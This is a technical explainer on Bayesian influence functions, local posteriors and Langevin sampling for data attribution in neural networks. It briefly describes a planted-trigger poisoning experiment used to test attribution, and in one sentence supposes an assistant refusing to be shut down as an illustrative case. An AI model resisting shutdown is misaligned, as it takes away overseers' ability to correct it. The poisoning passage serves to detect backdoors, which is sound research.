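The method did even better at finding planted examples. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of the training images and changed those images' labels, so the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each misclassified test image, information loss ranked all 50 responsible training images at the top, while EK-FAC found about 6% of them. This test probably favours methods that look for similar inputs, since the responsible images all share the test image's pattern. Comparing the network's internal features was enough to find 98.5% of them. When they instead removed each method's top-ranked examples and retrained BERT, a language model, on a text-classification task, EK-FAC's selections changed the most predictions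 at the smaller removal sizes. They did not test the covariance method.

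## Restricting the posterior to the neighbourhood of one trained network

The ordinary posterior covers every parameter setting that fits the training data well. To draw from it, a sampler would have to find all the regions of low loss in a space with millions or billions of dimensions and visit each one in proportion to its probability. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that this is far harder than exploring the surroundings of a minimum that training has already found. The full posterior is also unsuitable for most purposes, because they concern one particular network. For example, if someone asks why a particular assistant refused to be shut down, other networks with an equally low training loss may not refuse at all, so averaging over all of them would do little to explain that assistant's refusal.

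Kreer and colleagues therefore keep the samples near the trained parameters ŵ. They use a distribution that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to measure the complexity of a trained network.

### The local posterior

Let L̄(w) be the mean training loss, which is the total loss divided by n. The local posterior gives each parameter setting w a density proportional to

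**exp(−nβ L̄(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²).**

The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly it favours parameters near ŵ. With β = 1, the first term is the total training loss, as in the ordinary posterior. The second term, a penalty on distance from ŵ, replaces the prior. The theory Lau and colleagues start from uses a small ball around ŵ with a sharp edge, and the penalty is a softer substitute that is easier to sample.

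The penalty also keeps the draws from spreading without limit in directions where the loss is flat. Their standard deviation in each of those directions is 1/√γ.

In a large network, almost no draws from the local posterior lie close to ŵ, because small changes to many weights add up. If the data constrain only a few of the d parameters, a typical draw is about √(d/γ) from ŵ. For the network that Kreer and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with about 2 million parameters and γ = 10,000, that distance is about 14, although each weight moves by only about 0.01.

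The local BIF is the negative covariance of ℓᵢ and φ over this distribution. Raising the data weight aᵢ by η multiplies the density by exp(−βηℓᵢ(w)), so the exact rate of change is β times the negative covariance. Kreer and colleagues leave out the factor β. This does not affect rankings, because β is the same for every example.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues wanted to measure the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above its value at a minimum shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the coefficient is the exponent. If the loss has curvature in all d parameter directions, the coefficient is d/2. A flat direction adds nothing, and a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of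 distance adds a quarter. The model with prediction u + v has a coefficient of ½ because the data constrain one direction out of two.

To estimate the coefficient, one averages the mean loss over the local posterior, subtracts the mean loss at ŵ, and multiplies the difference by nβ. Lau and colleagues tested this on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Theory gives the true value for these networks, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for an ordinary image classifier, so there they only compared estimates with one another.

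### Damped influence as the first-order term

Suppose that ŵ is a minimum of the training loss and that the loss is quadratic around it. Let H̄ be the Hessian of the mean loss. The exponent of the local posterior is then a quadratic function of w, so the distribution is normal with mean ŵ. Its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix, is

nβH̄ + γI = nβ(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I).

The linear parts of φ and ℓᵢ have covariance ∇φᵀ(nβH̄ + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, as in the earlier expansion. To first order, therefore,

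**local BIF ≈ −(1/nβ) · ∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ (H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).**

Apart from the constant in front, this is the damped influence function, with damping γ/(nβ) on the Hessian of the mean loss. Kreer and colleagues derive the case β = 1, where γ is the damping on the Hessian of the total loss.

For the model of 100 examples with an almost flat direction, the Bayesian influence without a penalty was +0.2112. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the local BIF is −0.0080, which matches damped influence with λ = 0.1 to four decimal places. The localization penalty changes the sign of the influence, as damping did.

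The settings Kreer and colleagues used in their experiments therefore imply a specific amount of damping. The data include images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and text from Wikipedia and the Pile (a public collection of training text).

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Implied damping, γ/(nβ) | Movement of a weight in a flat direction, 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 |
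| ImageNet, example images | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Pile, main language runs | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| Pile, timing runs | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Wikipedia text, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.004 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the damping implied by Kreer and colleagues' method was about five billion times the damping constant of 10⁻⁸ that they used for EK-FAC.

As with ordinary damping, a direction in which the mean loss has curvature h receives the weight 1/(h + γ/(nβ)), so the score approaches GradSim where h is far below the implied damping γ/(nβ). The mean loss in the toy model has curvatures of 2 and 0.000008. Without damping, the flatter direction receives 250,000 times the weight of the steeper one. It receives 1.6 times the weight with the damping of the main Pile runs, and only 1.04 times with that of the CIFAR-10 runs. With the CIFAR-10 damping, the covariance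 barely uses the curvature of the training loss, although using that curvature was the reason for preferring influence functions to GradSim.

This calculation assumes quadratic losses and a sampler that has converged to the local posterior. It does not determine how close a real run is to GradSim, which depends on the network's curvatures along its gradient directions.

The retraining results on CIFAR-10 count against the simplest reading, since the local BIF predicted the results of retraining consistently better than GradSim did. Some of the directions that matter may have curvatures well above 50. The difference could also come from the second-order term. When the implied damping swamps the curvature of the training loss, the expansion becomes

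local BIF ≈ −(1/γ) ∇φ·∇ℓᵢ − (1/(2γ²)) tr(H_φHᵢ).

The trace, which has no counterpart in GradSim, is large when the query loss and the example's loss curve in the same directions. It adds up contributions from every direction in parameter space, and it remains even if the network fits an example so well that the gradient of that example's loss is almost zero.

Kreer and colleagues also varied nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10, which moves the implied damping from 0.3 to 1,000. After a burn-in of 100 steps, the accuracy stayed stable wherever the sampler's losses had converged. If the score had approached GradSim as the damping rose, it should have lost accuracy, so the first-order formula probably misses part of what the covariance measures there. In the language-model tests on the Wikipedia text, however, the accuracy depended heavily on the settings, and the best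 accuracy that Kreer and colleagues found was still below GradSim's.

### Temperature and localization as a choice of resolution

Kreer and colleagues describe β and γ as part of the definition of the local posterior, so changing either one changes the distribution being sampled. The step size and the number of draws affect how well the sampler approximates that distribution, and more computing can reduce the error. More sampling cannot show that γ = 7,000 is more correct than γ = 300, so the choice has to be judged by an external criterion, such as agreement with retraining.

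The recommended value in the theory of the learning coefficient is β = 1/log n. For the 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, this would make nβ about 4,400, but Kreer and colleagues used 200. Their local posterior therefore weights the data about as heavily as an ordinary posterior would weight 200 images. They give two reasons for treating nβ as a free setting. First, a network trained by gradient descent does not obviously behave like a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, so its effective amount of data may differ from n. Second, temperature controls the resolution at which one looks at the loss landscape.

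The idea of resolution comes from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025), which uses a singular value decomposition to split the statistics of text into patterns, called modes, and orders them from strong to weak. Chen and Murfet prove, under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients respond to the weak modes, that estimates of the learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold. In practice, the estimate then describes a data distribution with the fine detail removed. This would explain why estimates can be reliable even though a trained network is not at an exact minimum of the true loss. Inverse temperature acts as a "resolution dial" because it affects how much detail influences the estimate.

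For quadratic losses the dial has a simple form. The estimated learning coefficient is then

½ Σ h/(h + γ/(nβ)),

where the sum runs over the directions and h is the curvature of the mean loss in each. A direction counts as almost one half if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and as almost nothing if it is well below. The implied damping is therefore also the threshold at which a direction becomes visible. A setting such as this cannot be avoided by letting the temperature go to zero. The web post *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* argues that real training is noisy, so real networks never have exactly degenerate minima, and the coefficient is interesting only at a finite temperature.

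When the query in the image experiments is a photograph of a lemon, photographs of oranges help according to the BIF but harm according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, at different resolutions. At a coarse resolution, training on any fruit helps the network recognise fruit, while at a fine resolution, oranges compete with lemons. The toy model with an almost flat direction has the same structure. Its steep direction represents what two similar inputs share, its flat direction represents the small difference between them, and the amount of damping determines which direction sets the sign of the influence. The ImageNet runs have the highest implied damping in the table, so ordinary damping could explain the disagreement without any higher-order effect. Kreer and colleagues propose varying the settings systematically to see whether the influence of the oranges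 changes sign.

### How far the draws move in a language model

For quadratic losses, the covariance contains only the damped formula and the trace term. Whether sampling captures more depends on how far the draws move and how the loss behaves there. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured both for Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same kind of local posterior to study the learning coefficient.

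Ji and colleagues studied bracket matching, in which the model reads a string of nested brackets and predicts the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. They first identified the parts of the network responsible for this by switching components off and observing the predictions, without using the loss landscape. They then took one component at a time, either an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and shifted its weights in random directions, measuring each shift relative to the typical (root-mean-square) size of the weights in the same matrix. For every shift, they compared the actual change in the model's predictions with the change predicted from curvature alone. They repeated this for 33 components at all 154 published stages of training.

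They also defined a region in which a shift counts as preserving the model's behaviour. The loss and accuracy had to stay almost the same, and the predictions had to stay within 0.02 nats of the originals in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

| Typical shift, relative to weight size | Median difference from the curvature prediction | Cases in which every shift preserved behaviour |
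|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.65% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 18% |

The difference roughly quadruples when the shift doubles, as expected if the next term after the quadratic one is of fourth order. The loss is therefore very nearly a parabola within the region that preserves behaviour. Larger departures occur further out. When Ji and colleagues sampled seven components directly at six stages of training, one feed-forward layer exceeded the curvature prediction by 44% at a shift of 0.4, but the samples for the feed-forward layers had already left the region by that point.

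Ji and colleagues next ran the usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with the reference software's standard settings, which are γ = 100 and, for their data, nβ = 636. After 160 steps, the chains had moved the weights by a median of about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended in the region that preserved the model's behaviour. The loss had little effect on the distance, which was the same when they raised nβ to 1,700. They calculated that γ would have to be about 700,000 to hold the shift at 0.05 of the weights' size. The penalty would then be so strong that the training loss would hardly affect the draws, and the chain would sample only the normal distribution around ŵ. They concluded that tuning γ cannot produce draws that both stay within the region and respond to the loss. In their own measurements,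 they imposed the region directly by discarding draws outside it.

### Consequences for influence

The percentages in the table do not transfer to influence. The learning coefficient depends on an average of the loss, and averaging over random shifts in opposite directions cancels all the odd-order terms. A covariance multiplies two losses, and the product of a linear term and a cubic term is of even order, so it does not cancel. Ji and colleagues also measured predictions against the trained model's own, which makes the gradient at ŵ exactly zero, whereas influence starts from the gradients of individual examples. The part of the covariance beyond gradients and curvatures could be larger or smaller than their figures suggest.

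Very strong localization also affects influence less severely than it affects the learning coefficient. With γ at 700,000 and nβ at 636, the implied damping is about 1,100. An estimate of the learning coefficient from such draws provides little information about which directions the data constrain. The covariance between two losses reduces to GradSim plus the small trace term rather than vanishing. Computing GradSim takes only two gradients and no sampling.

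The distances do carry over, because they depend on the sampler and the penalty rather than on what one computes from the draws. A chain that settles at localization strength γ moves each weight by about 1/√γ in a flat direction. If we scale from the strongly localized cases that Ji and colleagues report, γ = 7,000, used in the main Pile runs, would shift the weights of Pythia-1B by roughly half to nine tenths of their typical size. The timing runs used γ = 300, which would allow shifts of two to five times the typical size if the chains ran long enough. These figures are rough, and the main runs used a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, whose weights may differ in size. But by these estimates, even the more strongly localized main runs are at or beyond the edge of the region where Ji and colleagues found the loss to be nearly quadratic. Kreer and colleagues also moved all the attention weights at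 once instead of one component at a time, which should change the model's behaviour more.

If the sampled parameters stay close enough to the trained network to preserve its behaviour, the method may give little more than a damped influence function while requiring more computation. Sampling further away can capture higher-order effects, but the sampled networks then behave differently from the one under study.

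Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the chains that strayed so far had a γ of 100, which is 70 times weaker than in the main Pile runs. Those chains also used the loss on a small set of bracket strings, a task on which Pythia-1B gets only about 60% of the closing brackets right. The model had never minimised that loss, so the chains could reduce it by fitting the strings, and in most cases the estimated learning coefficient came out negative. Kreer and colleagues instead sampled with the kind of text their models were trained on. A large shift in the weights also does no harm if it runs along a valley where the loss stays low, and the local posterior favours such shifts by design.

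Estimates from far-ranging draws have also proved informative. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used estimates of the learning coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, most of which coincided with interpretable changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. Ji and colleagues themselves found that estimates from their far-ranging chains followed the growth of a learned feature over training, measured by how well the distance to the last unmatched bracket could be read from the model's internal state. The rank correlation was 0.46 after they controlled for loss, weight size and training time. None of their measurements close to ŵ followed the feature. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring stages, which suggests a shared trend more than a direct link. The fourth-order part of the loss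 also followed the far-ranging estimates, but it did not indicate which components mattered for the task.

This evidence supports using the draws to measure complexity, but only indirectly supports using them for attribution. The comparison that Ji and colleagues made for the learning coefficient would also work for influence. One would compute covariances from each example's loss on a set of draws, and again from the loss's quadratic approximation on the same draws. If the two sets of covariances ranked the training examples alike, the sampler would be another way to compute damped influence. If the rankings differed, retraining could show which was better.

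## Drawing the samples with Langevin dynamics

The formula for the local posterior gives the relative probability of any parameter setting, but not a way to draw settings from the distribution. To draw them, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each step is like an ordinary training step with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters.

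### The algorithm

One run of the sampler, called a chain, works as follows:

1. Set w to the trained parameters ŵ.
2. Run the network on every training example and query under study, and record each loss.
3. Choose m training examples at random and compute g, the average gradient of their losses.
4. Update the parameters by **w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ g + γ(w − ŵ)] + noise**, where ε is the step size. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε.
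5. Return to step 2, and stop after T draws.

Further chains start from the same ŵ with fresh randomness. Each example's loss trace lists its loss at every draw from every chain. The BIF of a training example on a query is the negative sample covariance of their two traces.

The bracket in step 4 estimates the gradient of the negative log density of the local posterior. Without noise, the chain would move to the most probable setting nearby and stay there. Adding noise of variance ε makes a chain of small steps eventually visit each region in proportion to its probability. Each update uses only the m examples in the minibatch, whereas step 2 measures every example.

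In Kreer and colleagues' pseudocode, the first draw of every chain is the trained network itself, and the next few draws lie very close to it. In some runs, they therefore discard an initial stretch of draws, called the burn-in.

### How long a chain takes to settle

Suppose that the loss is quadratic and that the mean loss has curvature h in some direction. As before, the local posterior then has precision p = nβh + γ, and so variance 1/p, in that direction. If δ is the chain's distance from ŵ in that direction, the update becomes

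δ ← (1 − εp/2)δ + noise.

Each step multiplies the old displacement by 1 − εp/2, so the influence of the starting point falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 2/(εp) steps, the relaxation time. The variance of δ settles at 1/(p(1 − εp/4)), which is close to the correct value of 1/p when εp is small. If εp exceeds 4, the chain overshoots by more at every step and diverges. The random choice of minibatch adds a little more variance, which also shrinks with the step size.

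The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest direction determines how long the chain must run. In a completely flat direction, only the localization penalty acts, so p = γ and the relaxation time is 2/(εγ). For the published settings, the plain SGLD update gives the following results.

| Experiment | Step size ε | Chains × draws | Burn-in steps | Relaxation time in a flat direction | Total draws divided by relaxation time |
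|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 | 0 | 20 steps | 20 |
| ImageNet, example images | 10⁻⁴ | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 20 steps | 750 |
| Pile, main language runs | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 357 steps | 14 |
| Pile, timing runs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 500 | 0 | 1,333 steps | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia text, retraining | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 300 | 150 | 20 steps | 60 |

Each CIFAR-10 chain lasts five relaxation times, which is long enough for it to settle, although the early draws remain in the trace. The main Pile chains last about three relaxation times, and their burn-in ends when the variance in a flat direction has reached only 43% of its final value.

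The timing chains stop after less than half a relaxation time. By the last step, the variance in a flat direction has reached 53% of the value it would settle at, and it averages 30% of that value over the whole run. A settled chain would have the same average variance if γ were about 1,000 instead of the stated 300. Stopping a chain early therefore unintentionally strengthens the localization, much as stopping an iterative solver early adds damping to a classical influence function. Kreer and colleagues call these settings fairly conservative because they saw interpretable results from even shorter chains on the larger models. But interpretable results don't show that the chains had reached the distribution that defines the score.

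*Patterning* (2026) uses the same nβ of 30 and γ of 300 in its language-model experiments, but with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 times as large as in the timing runs. This shortens the relaxation time to 22 steps, and each chain has 300 draws. In a separate experiment on balancing parentheses, larger steps tended to make the sampler unstable, so the researchers used a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5,000 draws per chain. The relaxation time is again 1,333 steps, but each chain lasts for almost four relaxation times. Reducing the step size does no harm if the number of steps rises in proportion.

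### Preconditioning

These relaxation times are for the plain update. Kreer and colleagues report that preconditioned versions such as RMSprop-SGLD give better results over a wider range of settings, but they don't say which of their runs used preconditioning.

RMSprop-SGLD gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average V of the weight's squared gradient and multiplies ε by

G = 1/(√V + c),

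where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients therefore take larger steps. The multiplier applies to the variance of the noise as well as to the gradient, so a constant G leaves the target distribution unchanged. The relaxation time becomes 2/(εGγ) in a flat direction. A multiplier of about 13 would give the timing chains five relaxation times, so preconditioning could have solved their problem.

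The plain formula can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used RMSprop-SGLD on a small linear network with ε = 0.001 and γ = 5,000. Here εγ = 5, so plain SGLD would diverge in every direction. The preconditioned chain is stable only if the multiplier makes the steps smaller.

In practice G changes as the chain moves to places with different gradients, and an exact method needs an extra term to correct for this. According to Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), preconditioned SGLD typically fails to sample the correct distribution without this term, which takes a lot of computation. Preconditioning therefore helps a chain settle, but the resulting distribution may be slightly wrong.

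### Sampling only some of the weights

In all their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues sampled only some of the weights and kept the rest at their trained values. In most of these experiments, they sampled only the attention weights, which control how a transformer passes information between positions in the text. In the timing runs, they also sampled the feed-forward weights. EK-FAC is similarly limited to certain types of layer.

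Freezing weights makes sampling easier, but the BIF then describes how the network would respond if only the sampled weights could adapt. This can change the sign of the influence, as the earlier model with two parameters and an almost flat direction shows. When both u and v can move, the undamped influence of the training example on the similar query is +0.24, so the example is harmful. If v stays fixed at its trained value, u alone has a curvature of about 100 and the influence becomes −0.01, so the example is helpful. The sign changes because freezing v prevents movement along the almost flat direction, which produced the positive influence.

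When the feed-forward layers of a large network are frozen, the scores omit any influence that depends on changes to those layers. A low score could therefore mean either that an example has little effect or that its effect depends on the frozen weights.

### Covariance from a drifting chain

A chain that is still moving away from its starting point can add covariance between the losses of unrelated examples. This is an inference from the update rule, not a published measurement. Training has reduced most of the training losses at ŵ, so most of them rise as the chain moves away. Two losses that rise over the same steps have a positive covariance, so the BIF counts each example as helping the other.

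Even a modest drift can have a large effect on the correlation between two loss traces. Suppose the traces fluctuate independently but both rise steadily during the run. If each rises by a total of one standard deviation of its fluctuations, their correlation is 0.08. The correlation is 0.25 for a rise of two standard deviations and 0.43 for three.

Some shared movement belongs in the score, because the trace term counts losses that rise together when the chain happens to be further from ŵ. In a settled chain with 2 million flat directions, the squared distance from ŵ typically varies by only 0.1% of its average, but at the start of a chain it climbs from zero. Under plain SGLD, the CIFAR-10 chains complete most of that climb in their first 30 draws, and with no burn-in, these make up almost a third of the recorded draws. The scores could therefore partly reflect how steeply each example's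 loss rises around ŵ, regardless of the query.

The drift raises some examples' losses more than others, which biases the ranking towards the examples whose losses rise most. It also affects the posterior correlation, so dividing by the standard deviations doesn't remove the bias. A longer burn-in removes it if the chain settles before the recorded draws begin.

Pooling the chains can have the same effect even if each chain has stopped drifting. If one chain settles where most losses are high and another where they are low, the difference between the chains adds a positive covariance to most pairs of examples. Computing the covariance within each chain and then averaging would avoid this, but it would also hide the difference between them.

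### Noise in the scores

A finite number of draws also produces random error. The CIFAR-10 runs use 400 draws in total. If these were independent, the posterior correlation between two unrelated examples would have a standard error of about 1/√400, or 0.05. A normally distributed error has a 0.27% chance of exceeding three standard errors in either direction. So among 47,500 training images unrelated to the query, about 128 would have correlations above 0.15 or below −0.15 by chance.

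All the scores come from the same draws, so their errors are related. The figure of 128 is an average over many possible runs, and a single run could have far more or far fewer.

Successive draws are also similar to each other, which increases the error. If two unrelated loss traces both have a relaxation time of τ steps, where τ is fairly large, N draws give about as precise an estimate of their correlation as N/τ independent ones. The last column of the table gives N/τ for flat directions under plain SGLD. The 400 CIFAR-10 draws would be equivalent to about 20 independent draws, with a standard error of 0.22. Three standard errors would be about 0.66, so even a true correlation of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from noise. The ImageNet runs would have the equivalent of 750 independent draws and a standard error of 0.04.

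These figures are pessimistic because real losses also depend on steeper directions, which relax faster. The autocorrelation of a run's recorded loss traces, which measures how strongly each draw resembles earlier ones, would show how many effective draws the run has. The error falls slowly with more sampling, and a standard error of 0.01 requires the equivalent of 10,000 independent draws.

### A benchmark with known answers

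There is no general proof that SGLD samples correctly from the posterior of a neural network. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows with distance. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that even deep linear networks violate this assumption. With N layers, the training loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient grows faster than linearly with two or more layers. Earlier mathematical results show that a sampler with a fixed step size eventually diverges in such cases.

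The earlier one-parameter model with training loss w⁴ + 1 shows why this may not matter in practice. Without noise or a localization penalty, one step turns w into w(1 − 2εw²). Once |w| exceeds 1/√ε, each step overshoots by more than the last. With ε = 0.01, that threshold is 10, where the posterior density is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times its peak. The chain would almost certainly diverge if it ran forever, but this would take far too long for anyone to observe. With ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.4, which a chain soon reaches.

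Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested samplers by experiment. A sampler that correctly represents the neighbourhood of a minimum should estimate the local learning coefficient well, so they checked samplers' estimates on deep linear networks, as Lau and colleagues had done. Lau and colleagues had compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient at any of a network's optimal settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed optimal settings whose own coefficients they could calculate. They started with matrices of zeros and ones and multiplied them by random invertible matrices in a way that leaves the coefficient unchanged.

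One study compared plain SGLD with four other samplers: RMSprop-SGLD, a similar method based on the Adam optimiser, and two that use momentum. Each estimate used the last 5,000 steps of a single 50,000-step chain. The study tested the samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, at the most degenerate of each network's optimal parameter settings.

All five samplers had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSprop-SGLD and the Adam version were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less variable errors, and ranked the networks correctly more often. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

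Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSprop-SGLD partly because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its loss traces have large spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude. The Adam version becomes inaccurate more gradually, without an obvious warning. They saw a similar contrast with plain SGLD in a four-layer language model whose true coefficients are unknown. RMSprop-SGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training and returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

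But RMSprop-SGLD consistently overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate settings in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland couldn't explain why. At that size, the momentum samplers did best across both more and less degenerate settings. Deep linear networks also don't contain every form of degeneracy found in other networks.

The benchmark is good evidence for choosing RMSprop-SGLD over plain SGLD for attribution, but weaker evidence that the resulting scores are accurate. A slow drift along an almost flat direction can change the covariance between two examples that are sensitive to that direction, while barely changing the average loss and therefore the estimated coefficient. The benchmark chains also used 45,000 burn-in steps, while the published BIF runs used at most 150.

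### Choosing settings and recognising a bad run

Researchers still choose the settings largely by trial and error. Kreer and colleagues use the sampler in DevInterp, an open-source library, and say that the interaction between temperature, localization and step size in language models is not yet well understood. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the library's standard settings moved Pythia-1B far from its trained weights. Published values of γ range from 0.5 to the 50,000 that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses for a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

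Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit procedure for choosing ε, nβ and γ in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, where they estimate the same kind of covariance in networks trained on simulated physical systems. They try many combinations and plot the loss at each sampling step. In a good run, the loss rises above its value at ŵ and then fluctuates around a stable level. They reject settings if the loss has large spikes, never levels off or is strongly autocorrelated, or if separate chains level off at different values. When no combination works, they use more steps or larger minibatches.

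Their final settings include far more burn-in than those of Kreer and colleagues. For a 15-million-parameter transformer that models patterns on a grid, they ran 12 chains of 10,240 steps each and kept only the last 512 draws. For a smaller network that simulates colliding grains, they ran 16 chains of 2,000 steps and kept the last 200. They describe the best way to tune a sampler as an open question.

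A level loss trace is necessary, but it doesn't show that every direction has settled. In the grid experiment, ε was 10⁻⁷, γ was 0.5 and the constant c was 0.001, so the preconditioner could multiply the step size by at most 1,000. A flat direction would then have a relaxation time of at least 40,000 steps, about four times the length of the chain. Movement in a perfectly flat direction is harmless because it changes no losses, but almost flat directions can determine the sign of an influence score, and the average training loss reveals little about whether the chain has settled in them.

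If the chain's distance from ŵ is still growing at the end of the burn-in, the chain hasn't settled, even if the loss has. A training loss that falls well below its starting value is another warning, because it means the chain has reached parameters that fit the training data better than the trained network does. This happened in most of Ji and colleagues' chains that moved far from ŵ.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that, for one trained model, the estimated learning coefficient changed in proportion to the logarithm of γ. It concludes that estimates for different models are comparable only if the settings stay the same. The same caution applies to the size of BIF scores.

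Better preconditioning may reduce the need for long burn-ins. A 2026 workshop paper listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, reuses the curvature estimates that optimisers such as AdamW already compute during training. According to its abstract, this can greatly shorten or even eliminate burn-in with negligible overhead. The paper evaluates the samples by the quality of the network's predictions and uncertainty estimates, not by how well they work for attribution.

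The most direct test for attribution is to compute the scores separately from each chain and compare the rankings. If two chains with the same settings give different lists of influential examples, the lists mostly reflect sampling error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, because all the chains start at ŵ and can share the same initial drift. Repeating the comparison with a longer burn-in would help show whether the agreement comes from that drift.

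## From loss traces to scores, and what the scores show

Once the sampler has recorded the loss traces, calculating the scores no longer requires the network. Each score is the negative sample covariance of two traces, so a single set of traces yields the score of every training example on every query. The CIFAR-10 experiment records the losses of 47,500 training images and 10,000 test images at each of 400 draws. These 23 million losses are enough to calculate 475 million scores.

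### Covariance and correlation

Suppose that a sampler makes five draws and records these losses for a query and two training examples.

| | Losses over five draws | Covariance with the query | Correlation with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.4, 0.6 | | |
| Example A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Example B | 5, 2, 2, 4, 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The loss on example A rises and falls exactly in step with the query loss, but by only a tenth as much. The loss on example B varies widely and follows the query loss only loosely. B's covariance with the query loss is 20 times A's, but its correlation is less than half of A's, so B ranks first by covariance and second by correlation.

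The covariance estimates the size of an example's effect on the query loss. The correlation only measures how consistently the two losses move together, so an example can have a correlation of 1 and almost no effect. Kreer and colleagues use the correlation for all their illustrations because examples whose losses vary a lot can dominate the raw covariances. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also reports correlations.

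For a fixed query, only dividing by each training example's standard deviation changes the ranking, because the query's standard deviation is the same for every example. To first order, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between two curvature-corrected gradients, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. TrackStar similarly removes the effect of length by scaling every gradient to length 1.

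The discarded information can be useful. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) trained Inception-v1, an image classifier, on ImageNet after mislabelling 1,000 images at random. The variance of the loss over the draws averaged 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and it separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.96 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). They argue that a network has to memorise a wrong label, which requires precise weights that stop working after small changes. Ranking by covariance should therefore favour memorised examples, which helps in finding bad labels but hinders finding examples related to a particular query.

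### Scores for single tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss on each token is the negative log probability of that token given the tokens before it, and its loss on a text is the sum of these token losses. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their terms, so the BIF of one text on another is the sum of the BIFs of all their token pairs. Two texts of 150 tokens each have 149 × 149 = 22,201 such pairs, because the model doesn't predict the first token of a text.

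A token's influence is the effect of giving more weight to the model's loss on that token. The rest of the text stays in place as context, so this differs from the effect of adding or deleting the token.

The BIF provides these scores with almost no extra computation. Computing the loss on a text already requires the probability of every token, so the sampler can record the token losses separately instead of adding them up. Gradient-based methods need more work, because one backward pass gives the gradient of the total loss, in which the tokens' contributions are already combined. Keeping them apart requires carrying each token's contribution back through the network separately. Kreer and colleagues point out that a simple implementation of this needs memory proportional to the length of the text, which is prohibitive for large models.

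EK-FAC software offers a "per-token influence", but this is the effect of each training token on the *entire* query, so a pair of 150-token texts has 149 scores instead of 22,201. Summing the BIF over the query's tokens gives the same kind of score. Two texts coloured by "per-token influence" may therefore show different quantities, and Kreer and colleagues think this probably explains why their BIF and EK-FAC results on text differ.

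One can also average influence over groups of tokens, such as whole texts or all the closing brackets in a corpus. Lee and colleagues used groups of the second kind to track how one class of token influences another over the course of training. For covariances, averaging the losses within each group first gives the same result as averaging the covariances of all the token pairs, and is much faster. This shortcut doesn't work for correlations. Any average can hide strong effects in opposite directions, since equally strong helpful and harmful pairs cancel out.

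Comparing so many pairs also produces more of the chance matches described earlier. Among 22,201 unrelated pairs, about 60 would have correlations more than three standard errors from zero.

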